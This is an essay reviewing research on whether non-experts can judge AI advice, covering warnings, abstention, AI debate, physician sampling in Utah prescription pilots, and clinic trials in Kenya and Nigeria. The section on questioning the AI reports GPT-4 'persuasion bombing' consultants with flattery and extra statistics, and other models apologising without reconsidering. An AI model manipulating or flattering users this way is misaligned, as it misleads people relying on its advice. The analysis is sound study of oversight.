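A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is the same for every answer, so it can't show which answers are wrong. It could still prompt people to check, but the evidence for this is weak. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. In another experiment, interventions focused on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. The Kenyan business owners also received a warning with their AI adviser, and the weaker owners still lost money. If a general warning did make people more skeptical, it could easily harm those whose AI is much more accurate than they are.

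Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. In an experiment covering three kinds of task, people caught more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. For example, a shop owner who knows that a spreadsheet tool often mishandles refunds can test the refund formula. But someone has to find these weaknesses first and update the descriptions whenever the model changes.

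Stated confidence can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice if the AI is more often right when it is more confident. *Learning to Trust* found that people can learn to use such a signal if they receive feedback. But a non-expert may have little use for it. A worker who would answer 56% of yes-or-no questions correctly alone should still follow an AI answer that has an accurate confidence of 70%. The AI's confidence changes the best decision only if it is lower than the accuracy the worker could achieve alone, or if there is someone better to ask.

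People sometimes ask a chatbot a question that rests on a false belief, and the chatbot may correct them so politely that they don't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this by showing crowdworkers several kinds of response, including explicit corrections, indirect ones, and indirect ones that followed an affirmation. Most forms did not reliably convey that a statement was inaccurate. Non-experts are probably the most likely to miss a hint, since they have no other reason to doubt the statement.

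### An AI that declines to answer

An AI that declines to answer when it is unsure takes over some of the user's task of telling good advice from bad. This helps only if the questions it declines are mainly ones it would get wrong.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested how people react to an AI that sometimes declines to give advice. One group read that the AI would make recommendations when its input was likely to help. In two of their first six financial decisions, it displayed only "No advice available." It gave advice on both of the last two decisions. Among participants who rated their own expertise highly, this group accepted 53.3% of that final advice, compared with 38.2% in the group whose AI had never declined. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had sometimes declined (68.1% against 73.4%), but this difference could be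 due to chance.

The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes declined to give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* attributes their greater willingness to accept advice partly to this reduced demand. Other participants didn't find the task less demanding, perhaps because they still had to make a difficult decision when the AI gave no advice. The AI declined at random rather than when its confidence was low, so the experiment can't show whether withholding doubtful advice prevents mistakes.

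When an AI declines to answer a question, the non-expert still needs an answer. Take the non-expert from the earlier example, who gets 560 of 1,000 cases right alone and has an AI that gets 800 right. Suppose the AI declines 200 cases in which it would have been right only half the time. It is right in 700 of the 800 cases it answers. If the non-expert follows those answers and handles the other 200 cases alone, at the usual 56% accuracy, the total is 812 right, only 12 more than from following the AI in every case. Even this may be too optimistic, since the cases an AI declines are likely to be hard for people too.

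### Questioning the AI

A worker who doubts an answer can also challenge it by questioning the AI. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* summarizes the results. The consultants had to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and they sent 4,339 prompts in all.

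When consultants questioned a recommendation from GPT-4, it often responded with more statistics and other supporting information. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges produced a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A non-expert could easily mistake the extra statistics for further evidence.

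Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the researchers studied a 2023 model and that their task may not have had a correct answer. If the recommendation was reasonable, defending it was reasonable too. A count of persuasive replies also doesn't show how many consultants were persuaded, or whether they made worse recommendations as a result.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered questions on subjects such as health, law and history, and was then challenged with remarks like "That's completely false." Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, although 85% of replies validated the user in some way, such as with praise or an apology. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology,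 and 59% of those kept the claim unchanged, so an apology is poor evidence that a model has reconsidered.

On the factual questions, models were usually right to keep their claims, since about 96% of their initial answers were correct. The challenges also gave no reasons, so a sensible adviser would often have stood firm. But a model that always stands firm or always gives in provides the user with no new information when challenged. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, the lowest share, and an old, small DeepSeek model did so in about 40%, the highest.

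Challenging an AI's answer is a useful test only if the AI changes its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found the opposite in two very small models answering trivia questions. After a challenge, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 42% of cases and corrected a wrong answer in only about 13%. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested somewhat larger models that had space to reason before they replied. In most settings, a challenge led them to correct wrong answers more often than to abandon right ones. Those models were still tiny compared with the leading ones, and the questions were multiple-choice, so the results could be quite different for a current chatbot giving practical advice.

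People also have to challenge the answers that are wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined when real users object to what a chatbot has told them, and used another AI to judge whether the user or the chatbot was correct.

| | Users objected when the chatbot's position was right | Users objected when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
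| Chatbot agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users were about 12 percentage points more likely to object when they disagreed with the AI, but only about 5 points more likely when the AI had made an error. Someone who shares the AI's mistake will therefore rarely question it. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI criticize the output.

### Two AIs before a non-expert judge

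In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a non-expert who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone can recognize it when the opposing system points it out. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a text that was hidden from the judge. When the judge and debaters had access to the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

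*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions outside most people's knowledge, such as whether mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, raises safety concerns. Judges first chose between a true and a false statement. Most then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, the other judges heard a single AI argue for one of the statements. All the judges then chose again.

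| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Heard from a single AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |

One AI argues for each side, so judges can't raise their scores just by being more willing to accept AI advice. Any improvement shows that they got better at telling which side is right. The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but those judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of them might have improved just by guessing again. The percentages imply a group of 92, which is too small to distinguish a final score of 57.6% from guessing. The second group's result strengthens the case for debate, though its gain alone is not significant after correction for multiple tests.

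Even so, judges who read a debate chose the false statement about 40% of the time. In the first two groups, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 did better, choosing correctly 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of those groups. A worker could act on a debate when it leaves them confident and seek help when it doesn't.

Combining several judges' answers by vote also helped. After a debate, the group's answer was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

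Asking an AI directly would have been more accurate. Five models that chose between the statements without a debate, and without instructions to hold a particular belief, were right 85% to 93% of the time. Debate is designed for situations where people cannot assume that an AI is trying to give the right answer, or do not know how accurate it is. An ordinary worker with a reasonably honest and accurate AI may lose more than they gain by hearing an equally eloquent case for the wrong answer.

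A company could also use an AI as the judge, but Carro and colleagues found that reading debates did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fell from 85% to 79%, though that decline could be due to chance.

### When AIs agree

A worker might ask two AIs the same question and trust the answer if they agree. As with human experts, this helps less if the AIs make the same mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, if two advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. But suppose two AIs each get 20 of 100 such questions wrong, that 12 of each AI's errors come from a misconception they share, and that the other eight fall on different questions. They agree on 84 questions and are right on 72 of those, or 86%.

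Disagreement between AIs is a less useful warning when they share errors. The second AI would contradict 16 of the first one's 20 errors if their mistakes were independent, but only eight if they shared a misconception, and the worker would have no warning of the other 12.

Letting AIs discuss a question until they agree can lead them to abandon right answers. Carro and colleagues gave each AI judge either a true or a false belief about the general topic of a debate, then had panels of judges discuss the debate. In seven-judge panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. A worker is probably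 better off seeing separate answers from several different models than one answer agreed on by copies of the same model.

### Review by peers

Other people can supply knowledge that both the worker and the AI lack. Zhao, Pineda and colleagues tried this with small-business owners in Maryland (*Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, 2026). Their tool, BizChat, writes a business plan from an owner's description of the business and links each claim to the owner's words. Fourteen people attended three workshops, where they checked their plans alone and then discussed them with others.

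The links make it easy to spot an invented product or a wrong price, and a neighbor can help with the comparison. Some participants also compared plans using a printed list of criteria, and used their peers' knowledge to check claims they couldn't easily judge themselves. Such a group might have helped the Kenyan milk seller if another member had known how hard it was to find a reliable dairy supplier.

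This is early work, and the researchers did not measure whether the groups caught more errors. A plan that matches the owner's words may still be a bad plan. One owner later showed her plan to two people, one of whom said "it is official". That sounds like a judgment of how the document looked, and AI is good at making documents look right. Peers with the same gaps in their knowledge will tend to miss the same errors, just as similar AIs do.

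### Referring cases to an expert

An AI that declines hard cases becomes much more useful if an expert can take them. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 700 of the 800 cases it answered. An expert who got 85% of the other 200 right would bring the total to 870 correct out of 1,000, compared with 812 when the non-expert handled them. If the AI had declined 200 cases at random, it would have been right in 640 of the 800 it answered, and the expert would bring the total to 810.

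An AI's well-chosen refusal to answer can also be a better reason to call an expert than the worker's own doubts. When the same non-expert referred every disagreement with the AI to an expert, the total was only 806, and the AI had been right in 300 of the 360 cases referred. The comparison favors the AI because it assumes that the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and that the expert does as well on hard cases as on easy ones.

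Current chatbots do not seem to refer people this selectively. When challenged, the models in Alnasser and colleagues' study deferred to an outside authority, often by recommending a professional, in 57% of replies about health, 49% about law, and only about 14% about politics, where there is no obvious professional to consult. A suggestion to see a doctor may therefore depend more on the subject than on whether the answer is wrong.

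### Specialist sampling in Utah

Specialists can also check some of an AI's decisions without waiting for anyone to refer a case. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

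In a Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the later phase, they check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the system detects a problem, such as a drug interaction, it sends the case to a clinician.

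In both pilots, the patient describes the problem, the AI decides, and a physician may check, so neither relies on a non-expert to judge the AI's advice. This avoids many of the difficulties of human checking, but it gives up the better jobs that Autor hoped AI would create for workers with less training.

Each stage of review protects patients differently. Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. Later review may still catch a problem during treatment. Checking only a sample does little for the individual patient and mainly shows how often the AI makes errors. If physicians found no errors in 500 prescriptions, they could be reasonably sure that the error rate was below about 0.6%. If the AI then made ten errors in 1,000 prescriptions, a 10% sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one, and on average it would miss nine of the ten.

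These calculations assume that the physician recognizes every error. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of sound prescriptions in a row may stop looking carefully, as people did in the experiments on automation bias. Reviewers who see only the patient's account and the AI's decision also can't easily tell when the patient has left out an important symptom. These risks are smaller for acne creams than for most other drugs.

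### Who pays for the expert's time

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot and runs for 12 months, makes Nolla Health "fully responsible" for monitoring its system. The company presumably pays the physicians out of what it charges patients, which starts at $4.99 a month.

Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which leaves little to pay a doctor to review it. If a review cost $10, the figure Agarwal and colleagues used for a radiologist's time, reviewing every renewal would cost more than twice what the patient pays. Reviewing a tenth of them would cost an average of $1 per renewal. The real costs may be very different, but the example shows why a company would want to move quickly from full review to sampling. Nolla Health would need the state's written agreement to do this, as it would for any change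 to the safety protocol.

Liability gives companies a reason to pay for more checking. Nolla Health's terms of service cannot exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Liability is less clear for prescription renewals. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. Outside medicine, Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

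When a general chatbot tells someone to see a doctor or a lawyer, the user, not the developer, pays for the visit, so the developer has little reason to limit referrals to cases where an expert is needed. Referrals also do little for people who turned to the chatbot because they couldn't find or afford an expert. Having an expert check a sample of the chatbot's advice takes far less of the expert's time than referral, and the expert can be hundreds of miles away. A rural clinic could share one specialist with many others, provided it kept a faster way to get help with urgent cases.

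## How much domain knowledge is enough

An expert can support more workers who use AI if those workers can handle most cases without help. Several experiments offer evidence on how much the workers need to know, because they gave AI to people whose usual work varied in how similar it was to the task.

### Marketers and programmers as writers

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 78 participants at IG, a large UK online trading company. According to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026), 12 were web analysts, 26 were marketing specialists and 40 were technology specialists. The web analysts regularly write investing articles for the company's website. The marketing specialists had never written such articles but knew roughly what the analysts did. The technology specialists, such as software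 developers and data scientists, had no background in marketing or writing.

Everyone first outlined an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tools, and IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports these average grades:

| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
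|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders outlined articles about as well as the analysts did, and better than analysts working without AI. The marketing specialists also wrote articles nearly as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists stayed more than half a point behind. AI made practically no difference to the quality of the technology specialists' articles, which averaged 3.42 without it. (Rand gives 3.42 as their grade with AI, which hardly affects this result.) Across all participants, though, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 without.

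The apparent equality between analysts and marketing specialists is less certain than it looks in the table. If about half of the 12 analysts had AI, their average comes from about six people, and one unusually good or bad writer could have changed it a lot. The three groups may also have differed in more than knowledge. For example, a software developer might care less about a marketing article than a marketer does.

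### Poor judgment or poor writing

The AI could produce the text, so the technology specialists' main job was to decide what to keep. Interviews suggest that many of them chose badly. The researchers call outlining "conceptualization" and writing "execution", but these labels make it sound as if the specialists knew what a good article was and couldn't produce one.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. They cut marketing language, made articles too short to do well in search results, and deleted calls to action, which urge readers to do something such as open an account. One data scientist removed large parts of a draft because he preferred articles that are "clear and direct". These specialists judged the drafts by the standards they knew, those of technical documentation, and so rejected advice that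 was good by IG's standards.

Other technology specialists pasted in the AI's text unchanged, according to Harvard Business Review. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter that people working in a field they don't understand perform "at the baseline of the model". They may catch blatant errors, he said, but can't really improve its output.

These two accounts imply different remedies. The technology specialists should have edited less if their edits spoiled good drafts. But if the unedited drafts were mediocre, the analysts and marketing specialists must have improved them with knowledge that the technology specialists lacked. Grading the AI's raw drafts alongside the finished articles would show how much of each happened. Either way, most of the problem seems to have been judging the advice, though judging prose and rewriting it are hard to separate.

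Outlines may have been easier to judge because they follow a template. Someone who knows that an outline needs keywords, headings and key points can check for them. Some standards for articles, such as the right length and the need for a call to action, would also fit in a template. A one-page guide might therefore have reduced the technology specialists' disadvantage without teaching them to write, though it would have helped less with tone.

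### Consultants as data scientists

An older experiment had a more optimistic result. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, tested whether general consultants at Boston Consulting Group could do data science with GPT-4. The 487 consultants in the main analysis each attempted two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The tasks were to write Python code that cleaned and merged sales data, to check and interpret statistical work of the kind an AI might produce, and to predict the results of international soccer matches for an investment strategy.

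About half of the consultants used ChatGPT after 15 to 20 minutes of training. The others learned to use Google and websites that data scientists rely on. To set a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong without help from the user.

AI reduced the gap between consultants' and data scientists' scores from 63 percentage points to 14 on the coding task, and from 32 to 12 on the statistics task. It helped less with prediction, where consultants with AI still scored well below the data scientists' benchmark.

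According to BCG's summary, even consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' benchmark on the coding task with AI, compared with 29% without it. They could not write Python, but consultants often clean data with other software, so they knew what a correct result should look like. By contrast, most participants in the study where employees predicted staff departures did not know that 90% accuracy was suspicious. The coding result is good evidence for the weak form of the verification objection, since checking the output took much less knowledge than producing it.

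Consultants with moderate coding experience did 10 to 20 percentage points better with AI than novices did on all three tasks, including one that involved no coding. BCG suggests that coding teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check. Doing so would have helped with the prediction task, because ChatGPT tended to get the goal wrong when a user pasted in the whole problem. But people who have learned to code may also be better at quantitative work for other reasons.

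Consultants who had used ChatGPT were afterwards worse than the others at estimating which problems it could solve. They also did no better when answering technical questions without it, although they had spent only a few hours on the tasks and did not know they would be tested.

These consultants were highly educated and worked at an elite firm, whereas Autor hopes to help workers with modest training. Doctors reading scans outside their specialty are a closer parallel to a worker who takes over a task from a nearby profession. In a 2023 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, physicians who were not radiologists benefited considerably from AI advice on X-rays when the advice came with marks on the image. However, all the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected bad advice.

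### New and struggling customer service agents

Customer service provides some of the best evidence that people with little expertise can gain from AI in a real job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. A 2023 version of the paper put the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34% and suggested that the AI passes on the practices of the best agents.

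*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Some customer service agents, chosen at random, were given an AI assistant that drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and proposes a solution, which the agent can use, change or ignore. These agents worked faster and got better ratings from customers, and those with the lowest previous ratings gained the most. But their customers were no less likely on average to return with the same problem within three days. The better ratings may therefore reflect quicker and smoother service more than better solutions.

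The best fifth of agents at Alibaba got lower ratings and more repeat contacts with the assistant. Over-reliance probably doesn't explain this, because they used the assistant less than other agents did and were more skeptical of it. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents divide their attention between several chats at once. If so, a tool can worsen experts' performance even when they judge its advice well.

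Both studies show that weak performers can do better with AI, but not that they can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. If most suggestions are sound, an agent who accepts nearly all of them will do better. Many of the cases at Alibaba also involved routine problems, such as refunds and late deliveries, that have fairly standard procedures.

### A safety check for clinicians in Kenya

Decisions about patients are a harder test. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult tool, which used GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during a visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must read a red alert before continuing, but they can overrule it.

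*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had assigned at random. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found that clinicians who had used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

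A later trial tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the other group. Failure covered unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

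The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits of a better decision. Reviewers did find better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group.

The trial gives unusually direct evidence of how trained non-doctors respond to AI advice. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in just 28.4% of cases. Because so few of the alerts were bad, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to fully follow good advice. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient refusing a test, but these are unlikely to explain most of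 the disagreement.

### Health workers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement in Nigeria and found much less benefit. The study involved 21 community health workers in Kano who had three-year diplomas. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from an AI, and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

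Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments, and in 95% of cases they said the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians found little or no improvement. For example, the share of plans that omitted a needed medication fell only 2.5 percentage points, from 38%.

The AI made almost four recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The effect of the others was unclear. From the study's averages, it is possible to calculate how often health workers followed each kind:

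| Recommendations about | Followed if they brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if they moved it further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Everything, including what to ask or record | 37% | 34% |

The health workers had some ability to tell good advice from bad on prescriptions, more on what to tell the patient, and almost none on tests. Physicians aren't always right, and another AI classified the recommendations, so the percentages are approximate.

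The gap in knowledge about tests was large even before the AI was involved. Health workers wanted to test 54% of patients for malaria, while physicians ordered the test for 24%. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, and only 2.6% of patients had both symptoms and a positive test. How common a disease is at a given time of year is a small piece of domain knowledge, but it strongly affects whether advice to test for it is sensible.

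The results may differ from Kenya's partly because the studies measured quality differently. In Nigeria, academic physicians also reviewed the written plans of 59 patients, chosen because their plans contained serious problems or had changed a lot. The share of plans in which they found errors fell by 16 percentage points after AI assistance. Physicians who had examined those same patients found a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. The reviewers in Korom and colleagues' study also worked from records, so AI might have improved the notes more than the care. But the academic physicians had more training than those at the clinics and may have seen risks that the others missed.

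### What the successful cases have in common

The people who gained most clearly were doing limited tasks in a field where they already worked. Customer service agents settle complaints, and clinical officers mostly treat common illnesses with the help of national guidelines. The advice was usually sound, at least in the trial with Kenyan clinical officers, where reviewers rated about 4% of the red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate. The Kenyan small-business owners, who could ask about anything, were much less protected from bad advice.

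Penda also spent a lot of effort adapting its tool. It wrote local guidelines and examples into the AI's instructions, stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics didn't have, and raised the threshold for alerts when there were too many. A worker who opens a general chatbot has to supply some of that knowledge. Penda's results therefore show what non-doctors can do with a tool that experts have prepared for them, not that a non-doctor can safely rely on any good AI.

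Years of training are a poor measure of whether someone knows enough to judge AI advice. The Nigerian health workers had three-year diplomas and could barely tell good advice about tests from bad. But consultants with no coding experience could produce good code in 90 minutes, because they already understood what the code was supposed to do.

### Five parts of residual expertise

The experiments suggest that a worker with a good AI adviser still has to frame the problem, supply context the AI lacks, recognize an implausible answer, know when to refer a case, and carry out the advice. No study has measured all five together, but an invented example can show how they differ.

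Suppose a woman comes to a clinic because it burns when she urinates. The clinic worker consults an AI, which suggests five days of nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic often used for bladder infections.

Whether the AI's advice is useful depends largely on what the worker asked. A worker who asks which antibiotic to give for a bladder infection may get a correct answer to that question even though the woman has a sexually transmitted infection, which can cause the same symptom. It is better to describe the symptom and ask what might cause it. The consultants who pasted the whole soccer task into ChatGPT had a similar difficulty, because the AI answered a different question from the one they needed answered.

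The worker also has to give the AI relevant information about the patient that it doesn't have. Nitrofurantoin is generally unsuitable for someone with badly impaired kidneys or in the last weeks of pregnancy, so the worker needs to check for both and tell the AI. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms, and trained workers do this too. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the physicians' description of each patient's symptoms instead of the health workers', its test recommendations improved. Its prescription recommendations did not improve noticeably, so missing information was only part of the problem.

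If the AI recommends a dose of 1,000 milligrams instead of the usual 100, a worker who has handed out the drug many times will probably notice, even without knowing how it works. An error is much harder to notice when the advice would be right for a slightly different patient. If the woman also has a fever and pain in her side, the infection may have reached her kidneys, where nitrofurantoin doesn't work well. The drug, the dose and the five-day course all look normal, so only someone who understands what the fever and pain might mean has a reason to object.

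Such a worker doesn't need to know how to treat a kidney infection. It is enough to know that fever, vomiting or pain in the side means that the patient should see someone with more training. Knowing when to refer a case thus takes less knowledge than knowing the right answer, but it does take some, and a worker who refers almost everyone saves the expert little time. The Nigerian health workers said they would normally refer 77% of the patients in the study to a physician, although physicians considered only 33% seriously ill. (Some of the others may still have needed a physician, and the study included many patients whom these workers would not usually treat.)

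Even when the advice is right, a health worker still has to carry it out correctly. That means collecting a clean urine sample if a test is needed, giving the right number of capsules, and making sure the patient knows to come back if she doesn't improve. In one case in Nigeria, the AI told a health worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The worker had apparently accepted the advice, which was good, but the plan ended up worse than before.

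Some advice is useless without practical skill. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Kenyan clinical officer who, prompted by AI Consult, listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh that can be a sign of a heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the problem. To act on the prompt, she had to know how to use a stethoscope, recognize that the sound was abnormal, and understand that it called for a specialist.

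### What short training could supply

Missing context is probably the easiest part to fix, and software may fix it better than training does. AI Consult gives a red alert if a clinician has not recorded vital signs such as temperature and pulse. In Korom and colleagues' study, errors in taking the patient's history fell by 32%, about twice the drop in diagnostic errors. A tool can prompt every worker to ask the same basic questions, but it can't easily account for an unusual detail that nobody thought to mention.

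Referral rules also seem teachable. A clinic could give its staff a short list of warning signs, such as fever and side pain in someone with a urinary infection. None of the experiments in this section tested such a list, so it is unclear how many dangerous cases it would catch or unnecessary referrals it would cause.

Telling people to be skeptical is not a good way to help them recognize bad advice. The Nigerian health workers had learned to treat the AI's comments as potentially flawed and adopt only those they agreed with, yet they followed bad recommendations almost as often as good ones. Training would have to cover what a good answer looks like in the field. Olga Pirog, who led data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that companies should teach people what makes writing good instead of how to write. This could take far less time than full training in a profession, but the experiment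 at IG supports the idea only indirectly, because the marketing specialists presumably learned to recognize good content by working in marketing, not from a short course.

Framing a problem probably takes longer to learn, because it requires knowing what else the problem might be. Some of the consultants still got the prediction task wrong after brief training in ChatGPT. Since everyone who had ChatGPT also got the training, the experiment can't show how much the training helped. Practical skills vary more in how long they take to learn. Someone can learn to use a urine test strip in minutes, but recognizing a heart murmur takes supervised practice.

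Penda's experience suggests that people need support after their initial training. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult had training but little follow-up, and they left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than colleagues who could not see their alerts. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach others, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell substantially. Penda had also made the tool faster during the first month, so this support may not explain the whole drop.

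Coaching of this kind teaches people to follow alerts more often, which helps when almost all alerts are sound. With the AI in Nigeria, it would have brought many bad recommendations into care plans along with the good ones. The share of visits in which Penda's clinicians triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which is a better sign of learning. They may have been absorbing what the tool checks for, although some may just have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Workers can also lose expertise they don't practice, and Brookings warns that firms that use AI for routine work are hiring fewer of the juniors who would have built such expertise by doing that work.
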